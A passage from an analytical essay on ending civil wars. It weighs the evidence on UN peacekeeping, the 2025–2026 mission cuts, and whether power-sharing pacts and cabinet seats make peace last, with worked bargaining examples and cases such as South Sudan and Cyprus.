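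Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the research in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* and concluded that the field should move from asking whether peacekeeping works to asking how, when and why. Some studies on their reading list address selection by comparing wars that got a UN mission with similar wars that did not. This matching makes the results depend less on the choice of statistical model, but researchers can match only on what has been recorded. The reviewers had also written several of the main works in favor of peacekeeping. Still, UN News, in *Does UN Peacekeeping work?* (2022), counts 16 peer-reviewed studies supporting the claim that missions reduce civilian casualties, shorten conflicts and help agreements last. Selection is unlikely to explain all of these findings. The evidence that some missions help is much stronger than when it depended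 on Walter's six settlements.

### What a lightly armed mission can do

Walter argued that a credible guarantor needs, among other things, enough force to punish whoever breaks the treaty. Observers lack that force, and traditional peacekeepers can usually shoot only in self-defense. If these missions still reduce the risk of war, they must do so by means other than defeating violators. Fortna told Legatis (2011) in *'Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works'* that missions change incentives by making war less attractive and peace more rewarding, and also ease each side's fears about the other's intentions.

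Physical protection depends on force more than the other mechanisms do, because a few exposed soldiers deter nobody if no reinforcements will follow, as in Rwanda.

Early warning needs much less force. Suppose two equally strong armies split a prize worth 1 evenly, and war would leave each of them 0.1 worse off. A surprise attack wins with probability 0.65, so it is worth 0.55, more than the 0.5 each side already has. If observers spot the preparations half the time, and the victim then fights at even odds, the attacker's chance of winning falls to 0.575. The attack is then worth 0.475, less than 0.5, so unarmed observers with radios are enough to remove the reason to attack. But a warning helps only a party that can still defend itself, so observers are most useful before demobilization is complete.

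Monitoring also establishes who broke the terms. Without it, a local skirmish may look like the start of an offensive, and outsiders who want to punish a violation don't know whom to punish.

That punishment can be financial. Suppose the treaty gives the rebels in the running example the whole prize now and 0.2 in the second period, and donors offer the government a grant if it pays the 0.2. If monitors detect a breach nine times in ten, and donors then withhold the money nine times in ten, a grant worth about 0.25 is enough to make the government comply. If the government owes the rebels 0.6, the grant must be worth about 0.74, nearly three-quarters of everything the parties are fighting over. Aid can secure small debts in a poor country, but I don't expect it to restrain a government with large oil revenues that owes its opponents half the state.

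Consent also helps. *UN peacekeeping in Africa is working better than you might think* (Howard, 2022) contrasts peacekeeping with counterinsurgency missions, which deploy without consent, side with the government and often use offensive force. Peacekeepers invited by both parties mostly have to reassure people who would rather not fight.

Other researchers put more weight on military strength. Paris (2014) says that better financed and better armed forces are more effective, and a World Bank blog post argues that peacekeepers need the support and mandate to enforce the peace. In earlier simulations, Hegre, Hultman and Nygård (2011, *Simulating the Effect of Peacekeeping Operations 2010–2035*) found a strong effect only for missions with robust mandates. These findings are compatible with Fortna's. She studied whether an existing peace lasts, while the simulations also include ongoing wars,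 where observers have little to monitor. Every enforcement mission in Fortna's data went to a war with at least three factions, so the weaker results for enforcement may also reflect harder cases.

### Elections as recurring inspections

Monitoring and conditional aid work better when outsiders know in advance what to check and when. Aila Matanock argues in *Electing Peace* that elections provide the dates for these checks. She studies clauses in peace agreements that let the government's and former rebels' parties both run in post-conflict elections. No agreement had such a clause before 1989, and almost half of those signed since have one.

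Each election has visible milestones. The rebels must become a legal party, their candidates must be able to run, and the loser must accept the count. Outsiders are already watching when power changes hands, and if one side cheats, they can withhold party funding or other aid. They can do the same at the next election, perhaps long after the peacekeepers have left.

In Nepal, the Maoist rebels signed a settlement in 2006, won the first election in 2008 and fell to third place in 2013. Outsiders had set up a trust fund for the Maoists and used it, along with other incentives, to help prevent a return to fighting after that loss. According to Matanock, peace had lasted at least a decade.

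She compared 122 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2005. Conflict returned after 40 percent of them, and those with participation clauses had an 80 percent better chance of producing an enduring peace than those without. The clauses appeared just as the Cold War ended and outside powers became more willing to send missions, observers and money, so it's hard to isolate their effect. Parties may also agree to elections only where they already expect outsiders to stay involved.

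Other researchers have found that post-conflict elections in general do not make peace more likely. Matanock replies that many of those elections, such as Afghanistan's in 2009, took place during a war and without the rebels. The clauses she studies often limit what an election can decide, for example through ethnic quotas, so that losing a vote does not mean losing everything. Angola's 1991 agreement had such a clause, but the parties were back at war soon after the polls closed in 1992. The observer mission in Angola is the only one in the table above that ended in renewed war.

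### When the guarantor goes home

A guarantor has a commitment problem of its own. Before the signing, it can easily promise to return if anyone cheats, and the promise may secure a deal it badly wants. Once its troops are home, keeping the promise means spending money and losing lives in a war it thought was over.

South Vietnam depended on such a promise. The Paris accords of January 1973 left North Vietnamese troops in the South, and President Nixon privately assured South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, that the United States would respond forcefully to violations. American combat troops left by the end of March. The fighting never fully stopped, and Congress barred funding for American combat operations in Indochina from mid-August. North Vietnam captured Saigon in April 1975.

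In Laos, the government and the communist Pathet Lao agreed on a cease-fire in February 1973 and formed a coalition the next year. The government's American backers withdrew while many North Vietnamese troops stayed, and the Pathet Lao took full control in December 1975. In both countries, the terms had reflected strength that the weaker side drew from outside backers, so the withdrawal itself shifted the balance of power.

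Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen, in *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), offer another reason why a peace made by outsiders may not last. If a foreign power forces a cease-fire before the fighting has settled who would win, each side may still believe it could do better by fighting on, so the terms hold only while the pressure continues. Werner and Yuen studied cease-fires between states and found that those made under strong outside pressure were more likely to fail, though this could be partly because outsiders press hardest in the worst wars.

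Fortna's data on civil wars give some support to the strategist Edward Luttwak's view that peacekeepers prolong violence by preventing wars from ending decisively. Since 1947, the risk of renewed war was 88 percent higher with an enforcement mission than without peacekeepers, though the difference was not statistically significant. The main evidence for Luttwak's view is that peace was much more stable after one side had won. But those victories don't show what happens when peacekeepers stay out of wars that neither side has won. Among post-Cold War cases without a winner, war resumed in eight of the 23 with UN peacekeepers and eight of the 16 without, so leaving the parties alone often led to another round of fighting instead of a decisive end.

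### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The UN can promise much less peacekeeping than it could two years ago. Mail & Guardian's *UN Peacekeeping in Crisis* (2026) reports 44,208 uniformed peacekeepers in June 2026, down from 60,081 in June 2024. The United States still owed about $2.9 billion for peacekeeping after paying $102 million in September. The General Assembly approved a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion for 2026–27, about 10 percent less than the year before, according to UA.News's *Pakistan urges UN not to weaken peacekeeping missions over budget cuts*. Hegre and colleagues' strong-mandate scenario would have cost an average of about $15 billion a year.

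Missions are also closing. The Yemen mission ended in March 2026, and the Security Council must decide in November whether to extend the one in the Central African Republic. According to *Crise des Casques Bleus*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, the Lebanon mission is due to end on December 31, 2026 and the Western Sahara mission on January 31, 2027, and the UN has started no new peacekeeping operation since 2014.

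The remaining missions are doing less of the monitoring that makes light forces useful. An Arabic-language Lebanon24 report from September 2026 describes fewer patrols and less cease-fire monitoring across the African missions. In South Sudan, peacekeepers have closed or shrunk about ten offices and bases. In parts of Congo, they have cut staff and operations by around 30 percent, making it harder to reach isolated and high-risk areas in the east. Conditional aid is also losing force, because donors can't use the threat of withdrawing aid they have already cut off.

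Rebels deciding whether to disarm have to estimate how likely a mission is to last until the transition ends. In the two-period example, they needed a guarantee that was at least 83 percent reliable. If a transition takes three years and the mission has a 90 percent chance of getting adequate money each year, it has only a 73 percent chance of lasting. The 90 percent is invented, but yearly funding decisions make even a fairly dependable sponsor look unreliable over a whole transition.

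We do not yet know how much the closures will weaken peace. Past departures are a poor guide, because many missions left after doing their job. Howard, quoted by UN News, says two-thirds of the missions completed since the Cold War had implemented their mandates. Leaving because the money has run out may have a very different effect. Global Issues' *UN peace operations work to create, preserve peace* (2026) notes that states increasingly deploy missions to contain violence rather than to implement agreements, so many of today's peacekeepers have no settlement to guarantee.

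A peacekeeping mission that depends on the host government's consent is also vulnerable to that government, which it may someday have to restrain. HeadTopics reports that Mali's military government, unhappy that the UN stayed impartial, got 13,000 peacekeepers to leave in 2023.

### How long a guarantee has to last

Rohner (2022) argues in *Mediation, Military and Money* that peacemakers need to plan security guarantees for the medium and long term. How long the guarantees need to last depends on what the weaker side will have when the guarantor leaves.

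If the running example lasts ten periods and war permanently destroys a tenth of the prize, rebels who fight now expect 60 percent of what is left in each period, or 5.4 in total. A treaty offers them 0.6 in every period, and an outside force makes the government provide this until the force leaves. After that, the rebels get only what they can hold on their own.

| Share the rebels can hold per period after the guarantor leaves | Periods the guarantor has to stay |
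|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 10 |
| 0.2 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.54 | None |

A short guarantee is enough only if the rebels' weakness is also brief. They may be defenseless while they disarm but then gain officers in a new army, a party that can win votes, or control of a region. If nothing like that happens, the guarantor has to stay for almost the whole game, because a few years of peacekeeping would only postpone the date when the government can take everything.

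The cases mostly fit this. Mozambique's peacekeepers stayed through a transition that ended with RENAMO as a legal opposition party that still had some means of protecting itself. Sudan's 1972 settlement relied on a promise from Haile Selassie, who lost his throne in 1974. War returned in 1983, although the peace had lasted long enough to count as a success under Walter's five-year rule.

UN peacekeepers have been in Cyprus since 1964. They did not prevent the war of 1974, but the cease-fire that followed has held with them in place, and UN Peacekeeping's *Peacekeeping factsheet* still lists the mission among its 11 current operations. Outsiders can evidently stay for half a century if they are willing to keep paying, but no one signing a peace agreement in 2026 could count on them staying that long.

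## Power-sharing pacts: four kinds, and whether more of them means longer peace

Foreign troops eventually leave, so rebels may want protection that lasts after they go. The political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie argue that a share in running the state can provide it. Kane (2019), in *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace*, quotes an early article of theirs warning that combatants with an outside guarantee will still question how long the guarantor intends to stay and who will control the army and police once they have disarmed.

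In *Crafting Peace* (2007), Hartzell and Hoddie define power-sharing institutions as rules that determine how groups make decisions in the postwar state and which decision-making rights each group has. They distinguish four kinds.

| Kind | What the groups share or divide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Posts and influence in the central government, through reserved offices, vetoes or proportional elections | Bosnia's Muslims, Serbs and Croats each elect one member of a three-person presidency |
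| Territorial | Authority between the center and the regions, through federalism or autonomy | The Philippines agreed in 2014 to give Muslims on Mindanao a region with its own parliament |
| Military | The state's armed force, by merging the armies or letting each side keep its own | South Africa's settlement turned the white government's army into a multiracial one |
| Economic | Wealth that the state controls or redistributes | Nicaragua promised aid to demobilized rebels and stipends to the widows and children of the dead |

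The definition covers joint control, as in a merged army, and separate control, as when each side governs its own region. It is also generous, since Nicaragua's stipends gave the former rebels money but no say over anything. (Other writers use "power dividing" for a different idea, which is to limit government and split its authority among institutions instead of among groups.)

Suppose a pact gives the disarmed rebels in the two-period example enough officers, police or revenue to raise their chance of winning a later war from one in ten to three in ten. That war would then be worth 0.2 to them, so the government would have to offer them that much. If it also gave them most of the prize in the first period, they would get the 1.1 they need to settle.

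This works only if the pact gives the rebels something they can use against the government later. A cabinet seat that the president can take away is just another promise, and the rebels have the same reason to doubt it as the others. Hartzell and Hoddie call the peace that pacts produce self-enforcing, which seems right for only some of the terms they count.

### Consociational democracy and ordinary coalitions

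The idea of sharing power between groups is older than the research on civil wars. In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist Arend Lijphart studied countries such as Austria, Belgium and the Netherlands, which he called consociational democracies. Their institutions guaranteed representation to minorities, for example through grand coalitions of all the main groups and autonomy for groups concentrated in one region. Lijphart wanted to prevent a permanent majority from oppressing everyone else.

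*Managing Conflict after Civil War* (Hoddie 2014) traces the political and territorial kinds back to Lijphart's work. Lijphart did not consider military power sharing, because the groups he studied had no armies to merge. Former combatants do, and their ability to enforce the rest of the agreement depends on who controls those armies.

An ordinary coalition government also has several parties in the cabinet, but usually because none of them won a majority, and a partner may be in opposition after the next election. *Power-sharing* (Papagianni 2007) describes pacts as guarantees of inclusion, meant to reassure weaker parties that others will not exploit or marginalize them. The difference between coalitions and pacts is less sharp in practice, because researchers also count proportional elections as power sharing. These elections guarantee a minority some seats in parliament but no place in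 government. RENAMO in Mozambique, for example, ended up with seats in parliament but outside the government.

### Why several kinds might work better than one

Hoddie gives three reasons why a pact that combines several kinds should last longer.

The kinds may reinforce each other. A minority with its own revenue can afford to compete in elections, which makes its political rights more useful. *Crafting Peace* makes the same point about countries prone to military coups, where a group's cabinet seats offer little security unless it also has a place in the army. But these examples support particular combinations of kinds. A study that only counts the kinds in each agreement would give the same score to cabinet seats plus army posts as to cabinet seats plus widows' stipends.

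A second kind of power sharing may also protect a group if the first fails. Of 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 that promised military power sharing, the parties fully implemented those terms in only eight. If each of the four kinds independently had a 50 percent chance of being carried out, a group relying on one kind would have a 50 percent chance of getting nothing, while a group with all four would have about a 6 percent chance.

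The 6 percent figure assumes that the four fail independently. They might if failures usually came from a lack of money or trained staff, or from a local commander who ignored orders. But if the government decides to abandon the whole pact once the rebels have disarmed, all four fail together and the risk is still 50 percent. The commitment problem is about this second situation, so having all four protects the rebels least against the danger they fear most.

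The third argument is that conceding several kinds of power-sharing sends a costly signal of peaceful intent. Hartzell and Hoddie find that leaders make sacrifices at every stage. Opening talks gives rebels recognition, as when President Ahmad Tejan Kabbah of Sierra Leone negotiated with a movement notorious for mutilating civilians. Signing means giving up the hope of ruling alone, and it can split a leader's own side. After the Moro National Liberation Front (MNLF), a Muslim rebel movement on Mindanao, accepted autonomy in 1996, its members and other Muslim leaders attacked the deal as a façade of self-rule. Carrying out the terms then takes money and further concessions.

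A leader who plans to cheat can avoid most of the concessions in the last stage, so a long list of signed promises is a poor signal of intent. Sierra Leone's 1999 agreement made the rebel leader Foday Sankoh vice president and chairman of a commission over the country's gold and diamonds. He signed it, then obstructed it until UN forces arrested him in 2000. Hartzell and Hoddie treat private information and the commitment problem as causes of failed bargaining, and even sincere concessions would mainly address the first.

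### The two original studies

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, tested whether peace lasts longer when an agreement includes more kinds of power-sharing. For each of the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, they recorded how many of the four kinds the agreement specified and how many months the peace lasted.

They used survival analysis, which follows each peace until it breaks down or the data end. A peace that still holds when the data end counts as having lasted at least that long. Without such a method, Kosovo's peace, which was seven months old when the data for the 2007 book ended, would look as successful as one that had held for decades.

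This kind of analysis typically reports hazard ratios, like those for peacekeeping missions. When the variable is the number of kinds of power-sharing in a pact, the risk is multiplied by the ratio once for each additional kind. If the ratio were 0.7, one more kind would leave 70 percent of the original risk, and two more would leave 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7).

Hartzell and Hoddie found that peace lasted longer when agreements specified more kinds of power-sharing. In their 2007 book, they again examined 38 settlements and found that the total number of kinds was the most consistent predictor of lasting peace. Fighting resumed after 13 of the 38 settlements (34 percent) and after 32 of 55 military victories (58 percent). But victories were more common before 1990, so the peace that followed many of them had more time to fail.

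There are only thirteen failures to explain, so the results might have looked quite different if one or two broad pacts had been coded as failures, and at least one case is open to dispute. The book contrasts Angola, whose failed agreements had few or no kinds of power sharing, with the Philippines, where the 1996 agreement with the MNLF had all four and the former enemies kept the peace. But Kumek, Duran and Çiçek (2026), in *Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict*, score the same agreement 0.05 out of 1 for lasting peace, the lowest of the 34 they study.

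Hartzell and Hoddie measure whether the signatories went back to war with each other, while Kumek and colleagues count years of armed conflict in the 15 years after signing. The difference matters when a rival movement keeps up its own rebellion, as the Moro Islamic Liberation Front did until it signed an agreement in 2014. Ottmann's *Peace for our time?* criticizes the earlier research for looking mainly at renewed fighting between signatories. Hartzell and Hoddie's narrower measure is a fair test of whether a pact solves the commitment problem between two parties, but a poor measure of whether a country is at peace, especially if one group's share gives the others a reason to keep fighting for their own.

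### Is it the number of kinds or the choice of kinds?

Kane lists four later studies that also found longer peace where agreements combined several kinds of power-sharing. The studies cover similar decades and probably many of the same agreements, so they are not four independent confirmations.

Another possible explanation for the pattern, and a simpler one, is that only military and territorial power sharing matter. When Hoddie and Hartzell separated the kinds in 2005, they found an effect for these two and none for political or economic power sharing. If so, the number of kinds in an agreement would still predict peace, because agreements with more kinds are more likely to include both. If agreements picked their kinds at random, both would appear in one in six agreements with two kinds, half of those with three, and all of those with four.

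Mattes and Savun (2009), in *Fostering Peace After Civil War*, sort the terms by how they are supposed to work. Fear-reducing provisions, such as power sharing and outside guarantees, ease each side's worry that the other will take advantage of it. Cost-increasing provisions, such as separating the two armies, make it harder to resume fighting. In agreements from 1945 to 2005, they found that cost-increasing provisions reduced the chance of another war. The most promising fear-reducing provision was political power sharing, one of the two kinds of power sharing for which Hoddie and Hartzell had found no effect.

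The finding on costs makes sense if the danger is a surprise attack. In the earlier example of two equal armies, a surprise attack was worth 0.55 of the prize, more than the 0.5 each side already had. If a buffer zone raised the attacker's losses from 0.1 to 0.2, the attack would be worth only 0.45. But a government that faces disarmed rebels can keep everything without attacking. Raising the losses from war gives it no reason to share with them, and it weakens the rebels' threat to resume fighting.

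*The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (DeRouen, Lea and Wallensteen, 2009) predicts that terms requiring large concessions from the government will shorten an agreement's life, which is almost the opposite of the signaling argument. It reasons that the government will want to renegotiate, while the rebels may grow frustrated with delays or strike first because they expect the government to back out. In agreements from 1989 to 2005, military integration and regional autonomy were associated with longer peace. The estimated effect of political power sharing was negative but not statistically significant.

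DeRouen and colleagues explain this by classing integration and autonomy as smaller sacrifices for the government. Hoddie and Hartzell attributed their similar finding to the physical protection these terms provide, because a government that has given up part of its army or territory is less able to harm anyone. Both explanations fit the results, but protection seems more plausible, since it is hard to see why a government would sacrifice less by admitting former enemies to the army than by giving them a ministry. Neither explanation gives much support to the idea that any concession helps as long as it is a sacrifice for the government.

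### A replication with more agreements

*The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)* (Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues, 2020) collects 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 and repeats the main analysis in *Crafting Peace* on them. It uses the same type of survival model and nearly the same control variables, and looks at the five years after each agreement.

They counted six kinds of power sharing: political, economic, military, judicial, civil-service, and power sharing in other bodies such as commissions. They left out territorial autonomy because it gives groups separate authority rather than a part in joint decisions. Their overall conclusion did not change when they added it back in a further test.

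Each additional kind of power-sharing was associated with a 17 percent lower risk of renewed conflict (a hazard ratio of 0.833). Hartzell and Hoddie would expect a reduction, but this one was not statistically significant. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.59 to 1.19. If one agreement has four more kinds than another, the central estimate is that its risk is about half as high, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of nearly 90 percent or a risk almost twice as high. The replication therefore doesn't confirm that more kinds of power-sharing mean longer peace, but it doesn't give much evidence against it either. In the same models, the risk was about nine times as high if the conflict had been a high-intensity one.

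When Fontana and colleagues tested the six kinds separately, only power sharing in commissions significantly reduced the risk, with a hazard ratio of 0.36. One example is Burundi's Ceasefire Commission, where the government, the rebels, the UN and African organizations all had seats and decided by consensus. One suggested explanation is that parties usually set up commissions first, so they are more likely than other parts of a pact to exist in practice. Commissions may also let leaders avoid blame for unpopular compromises. The finding needs a second test, because checking six independent effects at the usual 5 percent threshold carries about a one in four chance of at least one false positive.

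The wider sample also has problems. It includes settlements of election violence and of fighting between rebel groups, where nobody may have had to demobilize. The countries in it signed an average of 4.8 agreements each, and a war that keeps restarting can produce a long series of agreements, each adding to the number of failed pacts.

### Counting pacts

Researchers disagree on which countries have shared power after a civil war. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, reports that James Fearon and David Laitin count nine cases since 1945, while Hartzell and Hoddie count more than 30. Melani Cammett and Edmund Malesky reviewed the same conflicts, extended the period to 2010 and found 53.

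Fearon and Laitin classify a case as power sharing by whether the rebels achieved their aim of controlling the central government or their region, and largely ignore whether there was a formal settlement. They reserve the label for outcomes such as the end of white rule in South Africa and Rhodesia. Hartzell and Hoddie go by the terms of the agreement. An agreement whose extensive terms were never carried out would therefore count as extensive power sharing for Hartzell and Hoddie, but probably not as power sharing at all for Fearon and Laitin.

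Some datasets count power-sharing rules that no longer operate. Sambanis points out that one influential study lists Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 among its best examples of inclusive power sharing because its 1960 constitution gave Turkish Cypriots a large role in government. But Cyprus has been partitioned in practice since 1974, and the government described in that constitution does not represent the north. When Sambanis reran the study's analysis of democratic survival with a different list of civil wars, the estimated effects of power sharing changed drastically.

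### Terms on paper and terms in practice

If the protection argument is right, a pact should help only when the parties carry it out. Jarstad and Nilsson (2008) examined this by looking at implemented terms. According to Kane, their results agreed with Hoddie and Hartzell's on the military and territorial kinds, and they too found little effect from political power sharing. In *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), Hoddie and Hartzell had already found that, among the 16 agreements mentioned above, peace was more likely to last when the parties completely carried out the military terms.

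Kumek and colleagues compare 34 comprehensive agreements from 1989 to 2012. They use qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that regularly occur together with an outcome, instead of estimating each condition's average effect. They score each agreement from 0 to 1 on five conditions (power sharing, transitional justice, institutional reform, international assistance and implementation) and on the outcome, whether peace lasted.

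No single condition was necessary for lasting peace, but five combinations of conditions were usually enough. Two of the five included power sharing in at least two areas, together with a high level of implementation and either broad institutional reform or strong international assistance. Each of these two combinations describes nine agreements, eight of which led to lasting peace. Two other combinations required that there be no such pact, and the fifth applied with or without one. Of the 25 agreements that fit one of the five combinations, eight still fell short of lasting peace.

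The table gives the number of agreements followed by lasting peace, with 0.5 as the dividing line for both the peace and implementation scores. Kumek and colleagues count only political, economic and military power sharing, so an agreement can have at most three kinds.

| Kinds of power sharing in the agreement | Well implemented | Poorly implemented | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 2 of 4 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 11 |
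| Two or three | 9 of 12 | 2 of 11 | 11 of 23 |

Pacts that promised more kinds of power sharing did no better. Agreements with all three kinds led to lasting peace in five of ten cases, which conflicts with Hoddie's description of failed extensive pacts, such as Rwanda's in 1993, as the exception. Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement, which many scholars regard as a success for power sharing, appears in the top row because the study leaves out the territorial kind.

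Implementation seems to make a large difference to the broad pacts, but part of that difference comes from where the cutoff for "well implemented" is set. Five failed pacts, in Cambodia, Rwanda, Tajikistan, Burundi and Sudan, score between 0.44 and 0.49 on implementation. If the cutoff were 0.44, the success rate of well-implemented broad pacts would drop to nine out of 17, compared with two out of six for the rest. In these data, near-complete implementation is associated with peace, but implementing most of a pact does not seem to help much.

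The causation could also run backwards, because parties stop carrying out an agreement when they return to war. The implementation scores cover the ten years after signing, so they partly measure whether peace lasted. Rwanda's score is only just below the line even though the genocide began eight months after the signing, presumably because the score includes steps the RPF took after it had won the war.

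### Do broad pacts go to the easy cases?

Settlements that would have lasted anyway may tend to include more provisions. Two sides that already trust each other a little can spend months drafting terms on courts, taxes and regional police, while bitter enemies agree only on a cease-fire and a few cabinet posts. The more detailed agreement would then last because of the trust. Hartzell and Hoddie found that the combatants' perceptions and the international environment influence how many kinds of power-sharing an agreement includes. The same conditions could easily affect how long peace lasts.

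The bias might also go the other way. Parties who feel safe have little need for guarantees, so the most detailed pacts may come from the most dangerous situations. If a broad pact halved the risk of war, but parties negotiated one only where the risk was twice as high, countries with and without broad pacts would return to war equally often. A process like this could have produced the "All" column in the table. The failures also fit the idea that broad pacts followed harder wars. All five failures among agreements with one kind of power-sharing or none were near misses, scoring 0.47 for lasting peace, while most failures among the broad pacts were much worse.

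Pospieszna and Schneider (2013), in *The Illusion of "Peace through Power-sharing"*, conclude that how a war ended explains whether a country adopts power-sharing arrangements, and that these arrangements do not prevent renewed conflict. If they are right, a pact may mainly be a sign that neither side could win. However, the bias towards harder cases could be hiding a real benefit.

To separate the two biases, researchers would need an instrument, something that affects war only through its effect on whether parties share power. Sambanis thinks nobody has found a valid one for cross-country studies of pacts. The closest attempt uses colonial history, because governments in former British colonies were less likely to include ethnic minorities. But colonial rule may have influenced later conflicts in many other ways, and that study concerns which groups held power in general, not the terms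 of peace agreements. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* tries to avoid the need for an instrument by modeling the government's decision to share power under threat of violence, so its answer depends on whether the model describes that decision correctly.

The claim that each additional kind of power sharing makes peace last longer is unproven. It rests on 13 failures in the original data, and the effect lost statistical significance in a larger sample and does not appear in the simple comparison of 34 agreements. There is better evidence that pacts covering more than one area usually last when the parties carry out nearly all of the terms. We do not know how much of that is because implementation protects the weaker side and how much is because peace makes implementation possible. Counting the kinds also leaves out how easily a government can take each one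 back. For example, it can stop paying a stipend much more easily than it can disarm a former rebel unit.

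## Seats and vetoes in government

A president can quickly make a former rebel a minister, and can often dismiss him just as quickly. This may be why parties carry out political power sharing more often than territorial or military power sharing. *Power-sharing: Institutions, Behavior, and Peace* (Bormann, Cederman, Gates and colleagues, 2019) cites figures from Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson that put implementation at about 75 percent for political pacts, 55 percent for territorial ones and 34.5 percent for military ones.

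The simplest device is a reserved post. By a custom dating from 1943, Lebanon's president is a Maronite Christian, its prime minister a Sunni Muslim and its speaker of parliament a Shia Muslim. Proportional representation gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes, so a minority that could never win a majority still gets seats. Some settlements also over-represent the smaller group. Burundi's 2005 constitution gave Tutsis 40 percent of the seats in the National Assembly, though they make up about 14 percent of the population.

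A veto lets a group block decisions. Burundi required a two-thirds majority for major legislation, so Tutsi members could stop a bill if they voted together, which they could not have done with 14 percent of the seats. Rotation gives each group the top office in turn. In Comoros the presidency passes between the islands. Johnson's *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection* says this encourages politicians to compete within their own island. Nigeria has alternated its presidency between north and south since 1999 without a formal rule.

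### What a seat and a veto protect

A cabinet seat gives a group information, because its minister sees budgets and draft laws, hears about appointments and may notice the army moving units towards the group's home region. *Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) argues that bargaining in the capital helps former enemies monitor each other, whereas groups that retreat to their own regions learn less about each other. In the earlier surprise-attack example, a warning half the time was enough to make an attack unprofitable. But ministers planning an attack on a group will presumably not discuss it in front of that group's minister.

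How much a veto protects its holder depends on what happens if no decision is made. The rebels in the two-period example were owed 0.2 of the prize in the second period. If a law assigns them that 0.2 until parliament repeals it, a veto over the repeal protects them. If parliament has to approve the money every year, the government can fail to pass the budget line, and the rebels have nothing to veto. A veto also does little against soldiers acting without legal authority.

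Vetoes can also provoke the attack they are meant to prevent. Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave the Turkish Cypriot vice president a veto over foreign affairs, defense and security, and required separate majorities of Greek and Turkish Cypriot legislators for tax laws. The Turkish Cypriot legislators blocked tax legislation in 1961. In November 1963 the Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed amendments that would have removed these powers, and fighting broke out the next month.

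### Can the holder keep the seat?

The main objection to political power sharing is that a seat in government reassures a group only if its holder can resist removal. A minister whom the president dismisses or jails can no longer learn what the cabinet is planning or use a veto.

South Sudan has tested this repeatedly with the same two men. President Salva Kiir dismissed his vice president, Riek Machar, in July 2013, and their dispute split the army that December (Takpiny, 2026, *South Sudan sets Dec. 22 for long-awaited general elections*). The war that followed had killed about 400,000 people by 2018, according to Swissinfo's *El gobierno de Sudán del Sur promete que las elecciones se realizarán*.

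A 2015 agreement made Machar first vice president and gave his movement, the SPLM-IO, about a third of the ministries. He returned to the capital, Juba, in April 2016 with more than a thousand soldiers. In July they fought President Kiir's much larger forces, and Machar fled. Kiir then gave the vice presidency to Taban Deng Gai, the SPLM-IO's former chief negotiator, so the opposition formally kept the post but Kiir had chosen who held it.

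The 2018 agreement made Machar first vice president again, alongside four other vice presidents. In March 2025, after clashes at Nasir in the northeast, the government put him under house arrest. Prosecutors later charged him and seven others with treason, murder and crimes against humanity, and their trial began that September. Eye Radio's *Court rejects live broadcast and adjournment in Machar trial* (2026) reports the government's claim that the clashes killed a general and more than 250 soldiers. By June 2026 Machar was appearing in court in a cage, according to the Associated Press's *South Sudan says it will hold first-ever election in December* (2026).

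Kiir suspended Machar as first vice president in 2025, after Machar was charged with treason. Machar testified for the third time on October 28, 2026, at the trial's 125th hearing, and called the case political, according to allAfrica's *Sud-Soudan* (2026).

If the prosecution is right, Machar's side broke the agreement first, and his arrest was a response. His lawyers dispute the digital evidence, which they say comes from indirect communications rather than his own devices. Whoever is right, his office did not protect him. Although both the constitution and the agreement named him to that office, the president could still confine him to his house and govern without him.

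The removal also created problems for Kiir. Government troops are fighting opposition forces again, and the SPLM-IO still holds territory. Its acting chairperson, Nathaniel Pierino, has threatened to treat anyone who registers voters there as a prisoner of war. According to Africa Intelligence's *South Sudan • New obstacles arise on road to first post-independence elections* (2026), only a scaled-down vote may be possible on December 22. So the movement kept some ability to fight, but its leader had given up his own protection by moving to a city that Kiir's army controlled.

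Northern Ireland makes it harder to remove a partner from government by tying two offices together. In practice, its first minister and deputy first minister come from the largest unionist and nationalist groups, and neither can stay in office without the other. When Martin McGuinness of Sinn Féin resigned as deputy in January 2017, the executive collapsed, and a new one wasn't formed for three years. The arrangement therefore also lets either partner shut down the government over almost anything.

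### Formal rules and actual practice

Taban Deng Gai's appointment shows why researchers need to study more than the text of a pact. Bormann and colleagues separate formal rules, such as reserved seats and mandatory coalitions, from what governments do in practice. They combine annual data on rules from 1975 to 2010 with data on which ethnic groups took part in government. They then use mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rules' effect on the risk of war comes from bringing more groups into government.

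Countries with inclusive rules had a larger share of their ethnic groups in government. Inclusion made rebellions by excluded groups less likely but fighting between partners in the government more likely. These effects roughly cancelled out, so inclusion seemed to make no difference to the risk of ethnic civil war when the two types of war were counted together.

Inclusion may cause infighting because it brings rivals close to the treasury and the army, where each has reason to fear that the other will seize everything. The fighting in Juba in 2016 fits this description. But the estimates are based on only 15 conflicts between partners and 35 with excluded groups, and the estimated changes are small. Moving from no inclusive rules to all of them raises the yearly chance of infighting by 0.023 percentage points, or about one more case in 4,300 country-years, and lowers the yearly chance of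 rebellion by 0.017 percentage points.

Bormann and colleagues also tested the reverse order, in which practice works through formal rules. Almost all of the effect of practice was still direct. This suggests that a group gains little from a rule that nobody follows, but does gain from being in government, whether or not a constitution requires it. Switzerland's grand coalition, for example, has no basis in its constitution.

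### Who gets invited into government?

Governments don't choose their partners at random. They may give seats to groups that could start a war and ignore harmless ones, which would make power sharing look more dangerous than it is. They may instead keep out the groups they fear most, which would make it look safer than it is.

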